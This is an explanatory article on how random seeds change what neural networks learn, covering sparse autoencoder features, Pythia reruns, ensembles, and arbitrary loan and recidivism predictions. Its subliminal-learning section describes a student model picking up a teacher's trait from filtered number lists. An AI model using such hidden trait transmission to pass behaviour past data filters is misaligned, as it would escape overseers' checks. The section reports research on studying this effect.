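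The autoencoder also starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. Only the starting weights differed. The order of the features is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching between the two autoencoders' features, once by the weights that detect them and once by the directions d. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45° or less) each time.

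Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight. Some unmatched features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in another autoencoder was active on short pieces of longer words.

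The overlap was higher with longer training and lower with more features. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller autoencoders of an older type, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable.

The low percentages probably exaggerate how much of the explanation depends on the seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features mostly responded to rare details of wording and had little effect individually. Groups of them covered much the same space in each run. For example, two autoencoders may represent the same plane with different pairs of directions.

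### Checking an explanation on another run

An explanation of one network has to be checked on a network from another training run, even if the two always give the same answers. A claim that the network adds angles would hold for all five of Nanda and colleagues' networks, but a claim that it uses frequency 14 would fail for four of them. Anyone who retrains a language model and monitors it through a particular feature will have to find that feature again. Rerunning the analysis on an unchanged model is also useful, because one autoencoder may miss a feature that another finds. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features to verify that it will never lie, but a list from one autoencoder cannot support that conclusion.

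Features with similar directions may affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore matches features by direction and also compares the effects of removing each feature in a matched pair. In the vision model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6.

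## Language models pretrained again from other seeds

Checking a result on a second training run takes a lot of computation when the model is large. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on 21 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This took 16 graphics processors almost three days, or about 1,136 processor-hours. Modern language models often learn from tens of trillions of tokens. At the same rate, training this small model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 million processor-hours, and a study of ten seeds would take ten times as many. Large pretraining runs are therefore rarely repeated, and most of the evidence comes from much smaller models.

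The earlier BERT experiments included only five pretraining seeds. Unlike BERT, the models behind chatbots learn to predict the next token, and researchers have only recently repeated that kind of training often enough to compare seeds.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

Pythia is a family of openly released language models for research on training. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five of its sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights) nine more times each. With the original models, this makes ten runs per size and fifty in all. Each run took 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens. The seed set the starting weights and the order of the data. It also changed the training sequences themselves, because the program shuffled the documents before joining them into sequences of equal length.

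Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar for nearly all runs of the same size. The models' internal activity also contained similar amounts of information about grammar and meaning, whatever the seed. But models of every size did no better than guessing on four of the eight tests, so the stable scores on those tests are not informative.

The runs agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal's team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for answers that match by luck:

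κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

From about step 10,000 until the end of training, κ between runs stayed near 0.5. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they agree by chance on 25% of questions, so a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer on 62.5%. More than a third of the answers would then differ between seeds, even though average scores hardly change.

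Agreement had been higher, at about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models were much less accurate. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the models were all choosing the same wrong answers.

They also measured gender bias, which varied considerably between seeds. They attribute this variation mostly to small or badly made tests, not to real differences between the models. This is a reason for caution about the earlier BERT results on gender, which also varied with the pretraining seed, though they came from other tests.

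### Two runs that went wrong

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for unusual runs by checking for scores more than two standard deviations from the average for models of the same size on the same test. They found only two among the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model. Both had sudden spikes in training loss and large drops in accuracy.

This rule can miss failures because bad runs raise the standard deviation used to identify outliers. If two of ten runs failed equally badly and the other eight had identical scores, the failed runs would lie at most two standard deviations below the average, so neither would count as an outlier.

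Both failures occurred at the largest size, but this is weak evidence that larger models are less stable. If two failures fell at random among fifty runs, they would land in the same size group about 18% of the time. Two failures in ten runs at 410 million weights are also compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

In the two bad runs, the weights became abnormal before the scores did. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each saved step with statistics such as their average size and spread, then used a statistical model to sort the steps into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two bad runs entered one of the states too early, never made the usual move to the next, and later returned to an earlier state. This was not a useful early warning, because predicting a run's final performance reliably took at least 120,000 of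 the 143,000 steps.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, found one of these runs to be anomalous by another method. They measured how much each training example moved the weights towards their final values:

influence = (squared distance to the final weights before the update) − (squared distance after it)

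An update that reduced the distance from 10 to 9 would have an influence of 100 − 81 = 19. In most runs, literary texts were relatively more influential early in training, and science and technology texts became more influential later. Of the three 410-million-weight runs that Nishida and colleagues compared, seed 3 did not follow this pattern. They note that van der Wal's team had already identified this run as an outlier, so the result confirms a known failure.

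They also compared runs of the 160-million-weight model in which only the starting weights or only the data order varied. Changing the starting weights had very little effect on the pattern of influence, and changing the data order had somewhat more. Each comparison used only three runs. Models with similar patterns may still give different answers.

### How models improve while growing apart

Answers to multiple-choice questions reveal only which option a model prefers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that Pythia models from five seeds gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

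KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) × log[ p(token) / q(token) ]

Here p and q are the probabilities from two runs, and the sum covers all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero if the two runs give identical probabilities. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of runs and 4,662 positions in held-out text, and found four phases.

| Training steps | Change in similarity between runs | What the models were learning |
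|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost none | Very little, as all tokens remained about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Sharp rise | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Sharp fall | How to use the surrounding text |
| 2,000 onwards | Slow rise in larger models | How to use the surrounding text better |

The loss kept improving throughout, even during the sharp fall. An example shows how both can happen. Suppose there are four possible next tokens, A to D, and A is correct. At the start, two runs give each token a probability of 0.25. Later they give the following probabilities.

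| Run | A (correct) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of A, has fallen from 1.39 to 0.92 in both runs. But the divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.42 because they have ruled out different wrong answers, so the first run also favours B and the second also favours C.

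After step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more alike again, and the rate increased with size. The smallest models did not, and finished about as far apart as they had begun. Seed 3, one of the five seeds, went wrong at 410 million weights. This probably made the largest models look less alike than they otherwise would have, so the trend with size may be stronger than measured.

Runs agreed most on common tokens and on grammatical words such as "the" or "of". On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the start. The average divergence therefore understates how much runs differ on rare names and technical terms, where the data constrain the models least.

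Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help runs become more alike. These are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They appeared at about the time the runs stopped diverging, but the learning rate also peaked around then, at about step 2,000, so the timing alone cannot show which of the two, if either, stopped the divergence. The researchers acknowledge that the changing learning rate may have affected their results.

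### Equal losses and useful disagreement

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured how much the seed changes the loss of a 300-million-weight model. They trained it on only 200 million tokens, repeated 16 times, with five runs for each source of randomness.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 |
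| Starting weights | 0.0076 |
| Data order | 0.0072 |

These differences are small. By the team's fitted curve, doubling the size of the model would lower the loss by roughly 0.09, about ten times the typical difference between seeds.

If the two sources contributed independently, varying both should have produced a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The observed figure was lower, which resembles the result for image classifiers, where one source of chance produced nearly all the variation. But with only five runs, the true standard deviation for both sources together could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.005 and 0.024, so the table cannot show whether starting weights or data order matters more.

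Models with almost the same loss had still learned different things. Kim and colleagues combined separately trained models by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The loss of such an ensemble is

ensemble loss = average loss of its members + log Z

where Z is the sum of the averaged probabilities before rescaling. Z equals 1 when all the members agree and is smaller otherwise, so log Z is never positive. In the four-token example, averaging the logarithms gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9. Rescaling raises the probability of the correct token to 0.44, and the loss falls from 0.92 to 0.81. The whole improvement comes from disagreement about the wrong answers.

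According to the fitted curves, a single 300-million-weight model had a loss of about 3.60, and an ensemble of very many such models would reach 3.34. That gap is about thirty times the standard deviation between seeds. An ensemble of five averaged 63.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 58.5% for one model. Varying only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit.

Kim and colleagues deliberately used far less text than usual for a model of this size, which may have made their results depend more on chance. They predict that ensembles would still help with more data, but this is an extrapolation.

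Averaging the weights of two separately pretrained models, instead of their outputs, gave an average score of only 35.4%, where guessing would give about 33%. The models' hidden units may have been in different orders, so the low score does not show that they had learned different functions. When models continued training from the same pretrained weights, averaging their weights worked slightly better than an ensemble.

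The choice of documents may also matter less than expected if they come from the same source. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes models with 400 million weights trained on five random samples from each of three text collections. Models trained on samples from the same collection differed little in accuracy.

### Stable averages and an unstable grammar score

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a language model learns better if it first trains briefly on sequences of matching brackets. They trained models on the brackets for 500 steps and then on ordinary text, while the comparison models started on the text from random weights. For a 3-billion-weight model, they ran both versions with three seeds, varying the starting weights and the data order.

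| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score without warm-up | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Change in that average with warm-up | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Grammar score without warm-up | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| Change in grammar score with warm-up | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Change on sentences with quantifiers | −8.7 | +3.9 | −0.3 |

The grammar test, BLiMP, checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. A researcher with only the first seed might have concluded that the warm-up slightly harms grammar and greatly harms the handling of quantifiers (expressions such as "every" or "at least"). With only the second seed, the researcher might have concluded the opposite about quantifiers.

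With three seeds, the 95% interval for the effect on the average benchmark score runs from about 1.5 to 2.1 points, but for grammar it runs from −1.3 to 1.8. The warm-up therefore improved general performance in this setting, but its effect on grammar remains unknown. One reason the first interval is narrower is that the score averages ten benchmarks, whose random variations partly cancel out.

The grammar score was also unstable within runs. In one long run with the warm-up, it fell from 79.5% after 84 billion tokens to 64.4% after 100 billion, while the average on the other benchmarks rose from 56.8 to 59.1. To reduce the effect of this instability, Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged scores over six saved versions from the second half of each shorter run.

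The experiment also shows that the starting weights can have a lasting effect on a language model. The two versions differed only in their weights when training on ordinary text began, and the benefit was still 1.2 to 1.6 points after 100 billion tokens in single runs. Starting from weights shaped by useful practice, rather than random ones, seems to have affected the average score more than changing from one random start to another.

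### How two groups of runs can look like a sudden jump

An average over seeds can also hide an ability that only some runs learn, as happened with the small models that turned statements into questions. If the share of successful runs grows gradually with model size, the ability can seem to appear suddenly.

Suppose a model scores 90% on some task if training succeeds and 25%, the same as guessing, if it fails. Suppose also that the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes.

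| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Possible score from one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 31.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 30% | 44.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 57.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 70% | 70.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 83.5% | 90% |

The average rises by the same amount at each step. But a researcher who trains one model of each size gets a score of either 25% or 90% for each. With these chances, the five scores will show a single jump from low to high about 57% of the time. The jump may come between any two neighbouring sizes, so another researcher using other seeds could find it elsewhere.

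Only a plot of the individual runs shows both groups. The median stays at 25% while fewer than half of the runs succeed and jumps to 90% once more than half do. The average rises smoothly, but at the middle size it is 57.5%, a score that no model gets.

A sudden jump can also occur because all runs improve sharply at the same size, or because the test gives no credit for partial progress. Several runs at each size can distinguish these causes from a mixture of successes and failures, which makes scores vary most near the apparent jump. In the example, the standard deviation between runs is 19.5 points at the first size, 32.5 at the third and 19.5 at the fifth.

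### When two models share a start

The random starting weights also affect what one model can learn from another. In experiments on what they called subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then had it continue lists of numbers. They trained a second model, the student, on these numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the same favourite animal, mainly when it had started from the same weights as the teacher.

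Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in small networks that recognise MNIST digits. These networks had additional outputs that played no part in the digit training. A student that learned only to copy the teacher's additional outputs became better at recognising digits, provided it had the same starting weights as the teacher.

The network worked through by hand at the beginning can show why. It had one hidden unit, with an incoming weight u = 0.5 and an outgoing weight v = 0.4, so an input of 1 gave an output of 0.2. If we add a second output, connected to the hidden unit by a weight of 0.6, its value is 0.3. One training step towards a target of 1 on the main output changes u to 0.532 and v to 0.44. In this updated network, the teacher, the second output has also risen, to 0.6 × 0.532 = 0.319, only because the two outputs share a hidden unit.

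A student with the original weights now learns to copy only the teacher's second output. To raise that output from 0.3 to 0.319, gradient descent increases u, which also raises the main output. If the student trains in small steps until it matches the teacher's second output, its main output rises from 0.2 to about 0.207. This is closer to the target of 1, although the student was never trained on that target.

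A student that starts from different weights may move in the wrong direction. If the weight on its second output is −0.6 instead of 0.6, that output starts at −0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first training step towards 0.319 reduces u to 0.463, which lowers the main output from 0.2 to 0.185. Training on the teacher's second output helps only a student whose weights connect the two outputs in a similar way to the teacher's.

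Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for a single step. Let J list how fast the outputs change with each weight at the shared start. If the teacher has taken one very small step, and the student takes one very small step to reduce the squared difference between their outputs, then

(student's step) · (teacher's step) = η × |J × (teacher's step)|²

The dot means multiplying the two lists of weight changes entry by entry and adding up the results, and η is the student's learning rate. The right-hand side is a square, so it cannot be negative, which means the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. The teacher's step reduced the loss on the teacher's task, so to a first approximation the student's step cannot raise that loss.

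Under the theorem, the effect may be small or even zero. The theorem also covers only one small step from exactly the same weights. In the experiment with favourite animals, an instruction changed the teacher's behaviour without changing its weights, and the student learned from filtered text over many steps. The theorem offers a plausible reason for the effect but does not predict when it will occur in a language model.

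### Limits of subliminal learning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the number experiments with open models and found that the effect depends heavily on the training method. LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a model, leaves the original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its size. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of almost 16.8 million.

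Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 lists of numbers and asked them for their favourite animal in 50 ways, collecting 100 answers to each question. In one experiment, the teacher model's favourite animal was the wolf. Before training, the student model, Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The researchers kept its usual instructions, which give its name as Qwen, during training.

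| LoRA rank | Wolf answers with the same instructions | Wolf answers without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect was strongest at a middle rank and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the instructions in the test differed from those in training. In another version, students trained with instructions that called them ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers when tested with those instructions, but in about 1% when tested with the Qwen instructions. Nief and colleagues also found the effect in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.1.

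Where the model stored the preference helps explain this. Nief and colleagues found that most of the effect vanished when they switched off the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in the instructions, and that most of it remained when they switched them on only at that word. The student had apparently learned to imitate the teacher's numbers partly by changing how it processed a word that appeared in every training example, and this change also affected its choice of animal.

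Even with the starting weights fixed, the strength of the effect varied with the random seeds. The seed the teacher used to generate its numbers mattered much more than the student's training seed. Sharing starting weights therefore does not ensure that a trait will pass from one model to another.

The claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA seems too broad, because the hand-worked student changed its main output without LoRA and the theorem does not require it. Nief and colleagues show that the effect is fragile in the open language models they tested. Cloud and colleagues found it more reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI has not published the details of its fine-tuning method, so it is unclear whether LoRA explains those results too.

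### What small models leave open

In 2024, Madaan and colleagues trained ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion weights each on 210 billion tokens, the largest repeated pretraining that van der Wal and colleagues mention. Each model has about 17 times as many weights as the largest PolyPythia, but the saved versions are not public, so other researchers cannot compare the models' answers or internal features. The models were also trained on little text compared with the tens of trillions of tokens now in use.

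It is therefore unknown how much two full training runs of one of today's largest models would differ. Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that larger models should become more alike, at least on common words, but they measured this trend only up to 410 million weights. The largest models may also have rare abilities or faults that no model that small could have, and an average loss would not show whether these depend on the seed.

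Even a developer willing to repeat the training several times could miss a rare failure. If a fault occurs in 10% of runs, there is a 35% chance that none of ten runs will show it. The developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

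## Decisions about individuals: when the seed decides the outcome

Equally accurate training runs can differ on individual inputs, and if the input is a loan application or a defendant's record, the difference affects a particular person. Suppose a bank could train its network many times and 60% of the runs would approve a certain applicant. Two runs chosen at random would disagree about her with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. But the bank trains only one network, so she gets a yes or no with no sign that another seed might have reversed it. Applying again does not help, because the finished network produces the same output for the same application.

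### Models that tie on accuracy

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines predictive multiplicity as the case where several models perform almost equally well on a prediction problem but make conflicting predictions. The paper compares the most accurate model with every model whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one of these models disagrees with the most accurate one. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a developer replaced the most accurate model with a single one of these models.

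Their simplest example is an exclusive-or problem with 100 people, 25 for each combination of two yes-or-no facts. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, so four classifiers tie at 75% accuracy, each failing on a different combination. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because everyone's prediction depends on which of the four the developer picks.

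Two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy is at most twice the best model's error rate plus ε. This limit is high in recidivism prediction, where models are often wrong. Marx and colleagues studied eight datasets about rearrest or failure to appear in court in the United States. Two came from COMPAS, a collection of defendants' records that the news organisation ProPublica analysed in 2016, with one covering rearrest for any crime and the other rearrest for a violent crime. In the first, the best linear model had an error rate of 32.7% on the training records. Among models at most one percentage point worse, the ambiguity was 44% and the discrepancy 17%. Across all eight datasets, the ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

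Marx and colleagues used an exact optimisation method to search for conflicts among these linear models, and it may have found models that ordinary training would never return. When they compared only 1,100 models fitted in a standard way with different penalties on the weights, the ambiguity was 10% and the discrepancy 7%. The 44% therefore measures how many decisions the data leave undetermined, not how often chance would change one.

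Ambiguity can also affect some racial groups more than others. For predictions of violent rearrest, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which examines risk scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, reports a different pattern for rearrest, with 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people.

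### One missing record or a new seed

Ordinary retraining can change a neural network's decisions. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, tested whether a prediction about one person can depend on whether someone else's record is in the training data. They trained a network, removed one record and retrained it from the same starting weights with deterministic arithmetic. They repeated this for 100 records and counted a person as affected if any of the removals changed the prediction about them.

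About 7% of people were affected in German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 people labelled by creditworthiness, and about 10% in Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One of the removed records belonged to a 39-year-old man who worked in the service industry and had left school after 11th grade. With his record, the network predicted with 87% confidence that a self-employed, college-educated woman of 51 earned more than $50,000. Removing it reversed that prediction and changed 603 predictions in all.

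The image classifiers diverged in a similar way after a change in the last digit of one weight. Removing a record also changes which of the remaining records share a batch, so the second run takes different steps from then on. The woman's new prediction therefore need not reflect anything about the man. When Black and Fredrikson used 100 different seeds instead of 100 removed records, the effect was similar in size, though somewhat larger on German Credit and smaller on Adult.

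A bank could not reliably find the affected people by looking for low-confidence predictions, because in most of the datasets many of them had predictions with more than 90% confidence. Linear models trained on the same credit and census records affected far fewer people, all of whom had predictions with close to 50% confidence.

Making a network less brittle in one way can make it more brittle in another. Adversarial training reduces a network's sensitivity to small changes in the input. But in most of the experiments it roughly doubled the share of people affected by the removal of a record, and on German Credit it nearly tripled that share.

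Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, isolated the effect of the starting weights. They trained 500 networks on each of several datasets and compared 24 at a time. Networks in a group of 24 gave conflicting predictions for 57% of the people in German Credit, 8.7% in Adult and 8.2% in a Taiwanese dataset on credit card defaults. A single dissenting network is enough to count as a conflict, so even a person approved in 95% of runs would get conflicting answers from 24 independent networks about 71% of the time.

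The seed can also change the reasons for a decision. The researchers ranked the inputs by how strongly a small change in each would alter the output, a common way to explain a prediction. For the same person in German Credit, two networks shared on average only 1.35 of their five most important inputs, compared with 1.0 for one network's explanations of two different people. A rejected applicant who asks which parts of her application counted against her may therefore get an answer that depends on the seed.

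A lender can also give the application to a language model as text. The model's decision should not depend on the seed used in fine-tuning or on how the instructions are worded, but both can affect it. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites research on these problems, under the names "fine-tuning multiplicity" and "prompt multiplicity". The disagreement between Pythia models is weak evidence about a model that predicts loan defaults well, because many of the Pythia answers were guesses.

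### Self-consistency and the gaps between groups

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how repeatable each person's prediction is. They resampled the training records at random with replacement, trained a model on each of 101 such samples, and computed the share of pairs of models that agreed. If B₀ models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", with B models in total, the self-consistency is

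SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

A self-consistency of 1 means all the models agree, and a value near 0.5 means they split about evenly. The applicant approved by 60% of runs scores about 0.52. The measure doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right, so a person whom every model misclassifies also scores 1.

Cooper and colleagues changed the training sample as well as the seed, and their main examples are random forests (collections of decision trees) and logistic regression (a linear method). For random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means the models split more evenly than roughly 82 to 18. For nearly a quarter of the people, the split was almost even. On Adult, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

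This instability also affects studies of discrimination, which often compare error rates between groups using only one or a few models. Cooper and colleagues found that error rates for the same group varied widely between models, so they averaged each group's rate over many models. They also let the models vote and withheld a decision when self-consistency, a measure of how often the models agree, was below 0.75. In a second version, each voter was itself the majority vote of several models.

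| Data and type of error | Gap between average error rates (points) | Gap with a vote (points) | Gap with a vote of votes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS by race, wrongly predicted to reoffend | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Adult by sex, high income missed | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages by ethnicity, positive outcome missed | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Earlier studies had often reported much larger gaps. Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the standard datasets are close to fair after accounting for arbitrariness, with Adult as one of two exceptions. Voting did not consistently reduce the gap, and it increased the gap in the mortgage data.

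The averages can hide gaps in individual models, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. If half of the models had a gap of 8 points against one group and half had a gap of 4 points against the other group, the average error rates would differ by only 2 points, yet every defendant would face a model with a gap of at least 4 points. The results are a good reason to distrust a claim of unfairness based on a few models, but they do not show that a particular model in use is fair. The error rates are also calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct, and those outcomes may reflect discrimination.

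### What a vote can fix

Voting makes individual decisions more repeatable. If the bank trains 25 networks and follows the majority, the applicant approved by 60% of independent runs has about an 85% chance of getting a loan. A second vote with 25 new networks would still give a different decision about 26% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 91 networks per vote. For an applicant approved by 51% of runs, it would take roughly 9,500.

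Many networks produce a score, which the bank can average instead of counting votes. If each of K scores has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

The first term does not shrink as K grows. For one applicant and one fixed set of training records, independent runs have a correlation of zero, so averaging can remove nearly all the variation due to the seed. But chance also decided which past customers are in the records, and all K networks share those records. If we count this source of chance too, the scores are correlated. With a standard deviation of 10 points and ρ = 0.3, averaging 25 networks reduces the standard deviation to 5.7 points, and averaging more cannot reduce it below 5.5.

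Voting also makes a mistake more likely when most runs make it. Suppose that another applicant would repay her loan, but only 40% of runs approve her. One network approves her with probability 0.4, while a majority vote of 25 networks does so with probability of only about 0.15, so the decision is more repeatable but more often wrong. Voting helps even less with weaknesses that nearly all runs share, such as those behind many adversarial examples.

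### Declining to decide

An ensemble can instead abstain when its members are too divided, and pass the case to a person. In the method of Black, Leino and Fredrikson, the ensemble gives an answer only if a majority at least as large as the one observed would occur at most 5% of the time if each network were equally likely to give either answer. Five networks cannot meet this condition, because even a unanimous vote would occur 2 × (½)⁵ = 6.25% of the time. With ten networks, at least nine must agree, and with twenty, at least fifteen.

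| Data | No decision with 10 networks | No decision with 20 networks |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Adult | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Taiwanese credit | 3.9% | 2.3% |

In these tests, no two ensembles gave opposite decisions about anyone, but one ensemble may still abstain where another decides. For the applicant approved by 60% of runs, an ensemble of twenty would abstain about 87% of the time. Two such ensembles would almost never contradict each other, but in about 22% of cases one would decide and the other would abstain, so chance would determine whether she gets an immediate answer or a review.

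The models tend to make more errors on the people left without a decision. With random forests on Adult, Cooper and colleagues found an error rate of nearly 40% in this group, compared with 17% for single models on everyone and 8% for the vote on people who received a decision. Abstaining therefore avoids many mistakes, but somebody still has to handle these cases. On COMPAS, almost half of the people would go without a decision at the 0.75 threshold. The vote of votes abstains less often but makes more mistakes, with an error rate of 14% on people in Adult who receive a decision.

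Abstention rates can also differ between groups. In the Adult dataset, the simple vote abstained more often for men, though Cooper and colleagues rarely saw large differences in other data. They argue that unequal abstention may be better than giving one group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. That depends on the review of abstained cases, which may be slow and may also be arbitrary.

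### Is arbitrariness itself a wrong?

Black and Fredrikson argue that arbitrariness alone can make a decision unfair. If a loan depends on whether a stranger's record was in the training data, the bank cannot justify its decision with consistent criteria that the applicant could understand. They point out that European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Cooper and colleagues argue that arbitrariness threatens the legitimacy of automated decisions, and they raise the question of due process.

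Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrariness is not a moral concern except in special circumstances, and that a single arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misclassifies. Human decision-makers also use some arbitrary criteria. They think the harm arises mainly when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same person may then be shut out everywhere for no good reason.

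The disagreement affects which remedy to choose. Suppose the applicant whom only 40% of runs approve applies to ten lenders, and their training runs are independent unless the lenders share a system.

| How the ten lenders decide | Probability that all ten refuse her |
|---|---|
| Each trains its own network | 0.6% |
| Each trains its own ensemble of 25 | 19% |
| All use the same network | 60% |
| All use the same ensemble of 25 | 85% |

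Ensembles are an improvement for someone who thinks each decision should be repeatable. But they also make lenders more alike, which increases the harm that Creel and Hellman describe. Random differences between lenders protect this applicant, since at least one lender will probably approve the application. For the applicant approved by 60% of runs, ensembles reduce the risk of being refused by every lender. Real lenders would be less independent than in this example if they trained their models on similar records.

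The central question is whether a loan applicant is owed a good reason for each decision or only a fair chance of finding a lender. A standard like the second would give a defendant little protection, because he cannot try several courts as an applicant can try several lenders, and one arbitrary prediction can do all the harm. The argument for tolerating isolated arbitrary decisions is therefore much stronger for loans than for criminal justice.

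### Choosing among equally accurate networks

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) point out in *Model Multiplicity* that when several models are equally accurate, developers can give weight to other values in choosing between them without losing accuracy. They also recognise that this freedom makes the final choice harder to justify. US disparate impact law covers practices that harm one group more than others, even without intent. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) propose that a company defending a discriminatory model under this law should have to show that it made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory one. They also want new regulations on algorithms to require companies to search for such models and use them.

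Such a search needs more than picking the seed with the smallest gap on one test set. The small gap may be due to luck, as the best CIFAR-10 scores were, and Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that gaps measured on single models are particularly unreliable. Testing the chosen network on data from new people would show whether its advantage is real.

Using a fairness criterion to choose between models may still not determine individual outcomes. When Marx and colleagues broke ties on the COMPAS data by the gap in accuracy between African Americans and other groups, 102 models remained within one percentage point of the best on that criterion too. Adding more requirements may not determine those outcomes either. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof that multiplicity is unavoidable when data are finite.

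Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy alongside the error rate, so that the people affected can contest a prediction or have a say in which model is used. They do not recommend one solution for every case, but they suggest considering a favourable prediction for anyone who receives conflicting predictions. A lender that did this would approve more people who go on to repay, but also more who default. When the models conflict about a large share of people, Marx and colleagues suggest it may be better not to use a model at all.
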